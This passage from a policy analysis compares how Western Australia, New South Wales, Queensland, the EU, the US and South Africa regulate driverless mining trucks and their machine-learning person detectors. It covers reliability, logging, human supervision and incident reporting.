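The code doesn't specify a measure for this comparison, though. The driverless trucks at Jimblebar hit other machines less often than human-driven trucks did, but had more trouble on slippery roads. A mine operator could therefore claim to pass based on collisions, while an inspector could fail the mine based on how the trucks handled slippery roads.

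The code recommends that the system shut down to a safe condition if part of it fails. It does not recommend that a truck stay stopped until a person restarts it, the protection that was missing at Christmas Creek.

The code also recommends logging every change to the control system, its settings and the mine's operating practices. Someone should approve each change beforehand and test the system afterwards, and acceptance tests should be traceable to a system version. These practices are useful for a learned component, but the code never mentions machine learning. A log entry such as "detector updated to version 4.2" would satisfy its wording without showing an inspector that the supplier had retrained the detector on different images.

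The code says that a company must send the regulator a project management plan before it opens a new mine with driverless machines, and that an existing mine introducing them should send an addendum. The suggested contents include the system's limitations, its safety integrity level and the means of investigating failures. This is the code's closest equivalent to aviation's approval before use, but it applies to the mine's project rather than to each software version.

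The code does not cover underground coal mines, remote operations centres, drones, trains or ordinary remote control. Leaving out remote operations centres is awkward because some controllers direct Western Australian trucks from Perth. The project plan has a heading for the central control room, but the code has no guidance on how many trucks a controller in Perth may supervise. The general duty still applies to remote operations centres.

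### A code written under an old Act

The code was approved under the Mines Safety and Inspection Act 1994. New work health and safety laws replaced the safety parts of the state's mining legislation on 31 March 2022, according to *Minerals safety*, a page from DEMIRS, the department then responsible for mines. The code remains in force because, as WorkSafe WA's *Work health and safety and transitional codes of practice* explains, codes approved under the 1994 Act continue as if the minister had approved them under the Work Health and Safety Act 2020.

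This keeps the code's legal weight but leaves its details out of date. The project plan and the incident reporting table both refer to the 1994 Act, so mine operators have to find the matching duties in the newer law themselves. ABLIS's *Safe Mobile Autonomous Mining in Western Australia Code of Practice*, a government listing for businesses, describes the code as a way to meet current duties but does not resolve the outdated references.

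Martin Ralph, the state's chief inspector of mines, told Australia's Mining Monthly that his agency was reviewing the code to match the new law and changes in technology. No replacement appears to have followed. The Mining and Petroleum Advisory Committee, which advises the state on mining safety, discussed codes on emergencies and psychological hazards in August 2025, but its *Communique 20 August 2025* (2025) does not mention the autonomous mining code. Its *Communique 17 June 2026* (2026) records an update on several draft codes without naming them, so the autonomous mining code could be among them.

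Committee members complained at the June meeting about lengthy processes and extensive approval requirements. The state has budgeted for three officers to write mining guidance, which may help. According to WorkSafe WA, the minister can approve a new code only after consultation between unions and employer organisations. That should give the people who work near the trucks more influence than they had in the 2015 working group, whose members came from mining companies, manufacturers and the department.

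### New South Wales and Queensland

The NSW Resources Regulator published its guideline on autonomous machines in September 2020. The guideline explains how the general duty applies to these machines and adds no new legal requirement. It cites a 2014 mining regulation that the state has since replaced.

The guideline's test differs slightly from Western Australia's. Under the guideline, an increase in the level of risk to workers "is not acceptable", whatever the reason for automating. Suppose a mine expects three serious injuries over ten years, two to truck drivers and one to people on foot or in pickups. If automation eliminates the injuries to drivers but doubles those to the other group, the total falls to two, but people on foot or in pickups face twice the risk. The guideline warns that autonomous equipment reduces risks for some workers and exposes others to new ones, so a mine should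 not rely on the total alone.

The guideline also treats any autonomous movement that endangers a person as a "material unwanted event", one that warrants the company's highest level of attention. The mine should identify the critical controls that prevent such an event, apply functional safety to the engineered ones and routinely check that they still work. Mines should manage software changes the same way as hardware changes. The guideline specifically warns against the temptation to use autonomous machines more widely without reassessing the risk, which is roughly what happened when Wilpinjong went from one dozer to four.

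Burns (2022), in *Regulatory considerations for automation*, states the principle that "the mine operator owns the risk". In practice, a mine should be able to show that it considered relevant guidance even where the law doesn't prescribe it. It must also include its controls in its formal plans for roads and for mechanical and electrical engineering, and review them after an incident.

In July 2025 the state published a much longer guide to preventing collisions between vehicles, the NSW Resources Regulator's *Roads or other vehicle operating areas* (2025), but it is unclear whether the guide covers driverless trucks. In May, AusIMM, the professional body for mining in Australasia, had commented that the second draft excluded both autonomous and remote-controlled equipment, and had asked the regulator to commit to covering them in future. The regulator's *Response to stakeholder feedback*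 (2025) states that remote-controlled vehicles are within the guide's scope "in a limited manner", but does not mention autonomous ones.

The regulator therefore reversed at least part of the exclusion, for remote control. Nothing in its response suggests that it did the same for driverless trucks, so following the guide may not be enough for them. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Principal hazard* (2025) does, however, set out a separate inspection programme for collisions involving autonomous equipment. Inspectors focus on mine layout, segregation, collision avoidance, whether the autonomous system is fit for purpose, and whether workers can isolate a machine and verify that it is safe.

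Queensland has a guidance note to help coal mines meet their legal obligations. It covers autonomous trucks, loaders, drills and dozers, and extends to underground coal mining, according to Australia's Mining Monthly. Western Australia's code does not cover underground coal mines. Queensland's binding requirements are again general. Jacques le Roux, the state's chief inspector of coal mines, told Australia's Mining Monthly that operators must develop effective systems for their own circumstances and work with manufacturers on controls such as proximity detection. His inspectorate then audits what they have done.

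### When European law requires an outside assessment

The EU's Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It binds manufacturers, importers and distributors, while national workplace safety laws bind mine operators. Manufacturers may assess most machines themselves, but an independent organisation called a notified body must assess some machines before sale.

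Safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" always need assessment by a notified body. So does a system of this kind built into a machine, though the notified body then assesses only that system. A person detector that triggers the brakes is certainly a safety component, but it is harder to decide whether it has self-evolving behaviour.

The phrase could cover any behaviour that software acquired through training. It could also cover only software that keeps changing after the manufacturer has sold it. Most careful suppliers train a detector, freeze it and then install it, as the technical report on AI and functional safety recommends. On the narrower reading, freezing the detector would take it out of the group that always needs outside assessment:

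| How the detector reaches the mine | Outside assessment on the narrower reading |
|---|---|
| In a truck or sold separately, and still learning in use | Always |
| Sold separately and frozen | Needed unless the maker fully applies harmonised standards that cover it |
| Built into a truck by its manufacturer and frozen | Not needed because of the detector |

The middle row exists because the regulation separately lists protective devices that detect people. Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has formally recognised for this purpose. Under the wider reading, all three detectors need a notified body.

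The narrower reading is strange because it would not require independent assessment of a frozen detector. Such a detector is safer than one that keeps learning in use, but it can still miss a crouching fitter because of a gap in its training images, and an independent assessor might find that kind of weakness. A mine buying a truck with a frozen detector should ask which reading the manufacturer used and could require an outside assessment in the contract.

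Other parts of the regulation apply regardless of how the manufacturer answers that question. Autonomous mobile machinery needs a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from the machine, stop it remotely and learn of dangerous situations. The machine must not operate when this function is inactive. Manufacturers must also enable a log of safety software versions that covers the five years after each upload. For self-evolving systems, data on safety-related decisions must remain available for a year.

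These requirements improve on the Australian guidance because they bind manufacturers and specify what an investigator should be able to find. But the supervision requirement doesn't limit how many machines one person may supervise or give them a minimum time to react, so a control room with 100 trucks per person could satisfy it.

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) was designed to add a second set of requirements. As adopted, it classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component of a listed product, such as a machine, and that product needs outside assessment. A frozen detector that does not need assessment by a notified body under machinery law could therefore also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk duties.

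Where those duties apply, the system's provider must design it to record events automatically, and must supply instructions that state its accuracy and known limits. People must be able to interpret and override its output, and to stop the system. An employer that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it, keep the logs for at least six months, and inform workers and their representatives before using it at work. Of all the duties in the Act, this duty to inform workers comes closest to giving the fitter an explanation.

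A law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Lawmakers also appear to have removed machinery from the AI Act's direct scope and left the Commission to add comparable requirements to the machinery rules. If so, a haul truck will not have to meet the Act's duties on logging, transparency and oversight until the Commission adds them to those rules, and the Machinery Regulation's own requirements will matter more until then.

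### Narrow but binding rules in the United States and South Africa

US federal law has a detailed rule on machines that detect people, but it covers few such machines. Since 2015, section 75.1732 of the federal mine safety regulations has required proximity detection on most continuous mining machines, which cut coal underground. The system must warn a miner and then stop the machine before it touches them. If the system isn't working, it must prevent the machine from moving, except to get the machine out of danger.

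This rule is a good model of a binding safe-state requirement because it specifies what the machine must do and what must happen when the detector breaks, though it does not set a failure rate. In 2015 the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal regulator, proposed extending the requirement to other mobile machines underground, but it has not finalized the proposal. The proposal does not cover driverless haul trucks at surface mines.

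MSHA issued a broader rule for surface mines in December 2023. It requires each mine to have a written safety programme for its mobile equipment, including a way to identify and evaluate new technology that could improve safety. Operators therefore have to consider person detectors but don't have to buy them. Neither rule contains requirements for machine-learning software.

South Africa has stricter rules on braking. Where there is a significant risk of collisions, Regulation 8.10 under its Mine Health and Safety Act requires diesel machines underground to detect pedestrians and diesel machines in open pits to detect one another. If nobody responds to the warning, the machine must slow down and brake automatically, and the system must "fail to safe". The automatic braking requirements for diesel machines took effect in December 2022.

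The regulation's coverage depends on how it describes each hazard. It requires a diesel haul truck in an open pit to detect a pickup, but its specific requirement to detect pedestrians applies to diesel machines only underground. Once a fitter climbs out of the pickup, the fitter's protection depends on the mine's broader duty to prevent injuries. The regulation also calls for the system to warn an operator, but a driverless truck has none on board.

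### What binds a mine on the three properties

Most of these laws require some form of reliability. Far fewer require an explanation, and none sets a test for whether a supervisor can act in time.

| Law or guidance | Reliability | Explanation | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia | **Binding:** general duty. **Guidance:** safe state, equal safety | **Binding:** training and information. **Guidance:** change logs | **Binding:** competence. **Guidance:** response to alarms |
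| New South Wales | **Binding:** general duty. **Guidance:** functional safety for critical controls | **Binding:** training and information. **Absent:** reasons for a learned decision | **Guidance:** stop systems, isolation and choice of mode |
| EU Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | **Binding:** safety requirements and, for some products, outside assessment | **Binding:** instructions and software log; decision data for self-evolving systems | **Binding:** supervisory function |
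| EU AI Act, where its high-risk duties apply | **Binding later:** accuracy and robustness | **Binding later:** instructions and event logs | **Binding later:** ability to interpret, override and stop |
| United States | **Binding:** automatic stop on certain underground coal machines | **Binding:** training. **Absent:** reasons for a learned decision | **Absent:** any test of remote supervision |
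| South Africa | **Binding:** automatic braking on listed machines | **Binding:** training. **Absent:** reasons for a learned decision | **Absent:** any test of remote supervision |

None of the entries under reliability limits how often a system may fail to detect people. The EU comes closest, since the AI Act would require a provider to declare the system's accuracy. However, the provider could declare an average over video frames, which can hide the most dangerous misses.

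### What an inspector can demand

Inspectors in all of these countries can stop a dangerous machine. In Western Australia and New South Wales, they can also enter a mine, question people and require documents. After the Jimblebar collision, the regulator issued a notice requiring adequate controls while it investigated, without having to prove that the software was faulty.

These powers are much less useful for judging a learned component before an accident. An inspector can demand a test report only if one exists. If the mine's only evidence is a brochure's figure of 98% accuracy, the inspector has to argue that a reasonable company would have asked for more, and may have no specialist to identify what is missing.

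The duty on manufacturers offers a better route. The work health and safety Acts in both states require designers and manufacturers to test equipment as far as is needed to make it safe, and to pass on the results and the conditions for safe use. Neither Act mentions training data, but an inspector could already ask for a detector's miss rate in dust, which is a test result, and for a limit such as "not shown to work beyond 40 metres in dust", which is a condition for safe use.

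### Which incidents reach the regulator

Western Australia's code suggests how to classify incidents involving autonomous machines. The New South Wales guideline has a shorter list of incidents that mines must report by law:

| Event | Western Australia's 2015 code | New South Wales guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Truck leaves its permitted area because of a malfunction | Reportable | Reportable if it is a loss of control |
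| Truck starts moving when the area isn't clear | Reportable | Reportable if the movement is unintended |
| Truck fails to stop when commanded | Reportable | Reportable |
| Truck hits another vehicle | Reportable | Reportable |
| Near miss with an oncoming vehicle | Potentially reportable | Not on this list, though other duties may apply |
| Unexpected switch between modes | Potentially reportable | Not on this list unless the machine moves |
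| Truck fails to start | Not reportable | Not on this list |

The Western Australian scheme is poorly suited to the worst failure of a learned detector. If the detector treats a fitter as dust, the truck receives no command to stop, so it has not failed to stop "when so commanded". If the truck then passes a metre from the fitter, the event is at most "potentially reportable", and whether it is reportable depends partly on the manager's opinion. The New South Wales wording suits this failure better because it refers to a failure to stop without requiring a command.

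Some missed detections would not appear in either system. Suppose an engineer replays old recordings through a new version of the detector and finds that the old version failed to detect someone behind a locked gate. Nobody was in danger, so there was no incident. But the old version may be running at another mine, on a road without a gate, and the engineer has no clear duty to tell anyone there.

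The public learns of only some of the incidents that mines record. Western Australia released summaries of 53 driverless-truck incidents for 2010 to 2021, whereas the Jimblebar mine alone recorded 432 between the 2014 and 2018 financial years. Most of these were probably too minor to publish individually, since trucks leaving their lanes made up the largest group. But a count of lane departures by month and software version would have given other mines early warning about wet roads.

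New South Wales publishes weekly incident summaries and some full investigations, including the one on Wilpinjong. Its regulator recorded 783 adverse vehicle interactions at surface mines in five years, about three a week, according to The Coalface's *A new direction to improve safety*. That total is of little use for assessing driverless trucks unless the regulator counts their interactions separately and divides by their hours of operation.

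The state has since added a form that mines must complete after every reportable vehicle interaction. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Roads or other vehicle operating areas ancillary reporting requirements* describes it as a way to assess all incidents in a common framework and language. The framework comes from the 2025 guide, so the same doubt about driverless trucks applies to the form. A form built around a driver's fatigue or attention would not record a lost radio link or a retrained detector.

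Western Australia's reporting may also change. Members of the Mining and Petroleum Advisory Committee noted in June 2026 that the state's injury data arrived late and often failed to reveal emerging problems. WorkSafe WA is working on an interactive dashboard, and submissions to a review of the 2020 Act raised the definition of notifiable incidents. In the United States, MSHA already publishes a database of individual accident and injury reports, but these don't record how often machines encountered people, so nobody can calculate a miss rate from them.

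### General duties or specific rules for AI

According to Australia's Mining Monthly, Peter O'Loughlin, a senior mines inspector who helped set up Western Australia's approach, told a mining conference that he firmly favours risk-based rules over prescriptive ones because risk-based rules let autonomous systems keep developing. There are good arguments for his position. A rule written in 2015 around laser sensors might have discouraged better radar, and a detection distance suited to one mine's roads could be far too short for another. A general duty also adapts as knowledge improves. Once some mines connect rain gauges to their trucks' speed limits, other mines will find it harder to argue that doing so is impracticable.

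But that process depends on someone testing the argument. At Wilpinjong, the regulator closely examined the decision to leave out electronic collision avoidance only after the dozer had hit the excavator. A specific rule would have settled the matter earlier, though it might have forced mines to buy equipment that didn't yet work well.

Jason Hill of the Mining and Energy Union wants Queensland to update its coal mining safety Act for autonomous machinery and include clear guidelines for people who start machines remotely. His case is strongest on restarts, because the hazard is simple and has recurred at several mines. The law could require a truck that loses communications to stay stopped until someone has checked the area, regardless of which sensors or algorithms it uses.

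Older regulations that refer to drivers may not apply directly to driverless vehicles, according to the law firm Dentons. If a rule requires "the driver" to give way, a mine could claim that it doesn't bind a driverless truck, or a cautious inspector could decide that the truck can't comply. British Columbia has responded by adding a regime for autonomous mining to its mine safety code, which shows that a mining regulator can write specific provisions without waiting for a general law on AI.

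Whether specific rules would become outdated depends on what they specify. The European phrase "self-evolving behaviour" describes a kind of software, and people may argue for years about which products it covers. By contrast, the US requirement that a machine must not move when its detector isn't working is more than ten years old and suits a neural network as well as a magnetic tag. A duty to report how often a truck fails to stop for a person would last just as well, because it would mean the same thing after the supplier replaced the camera.
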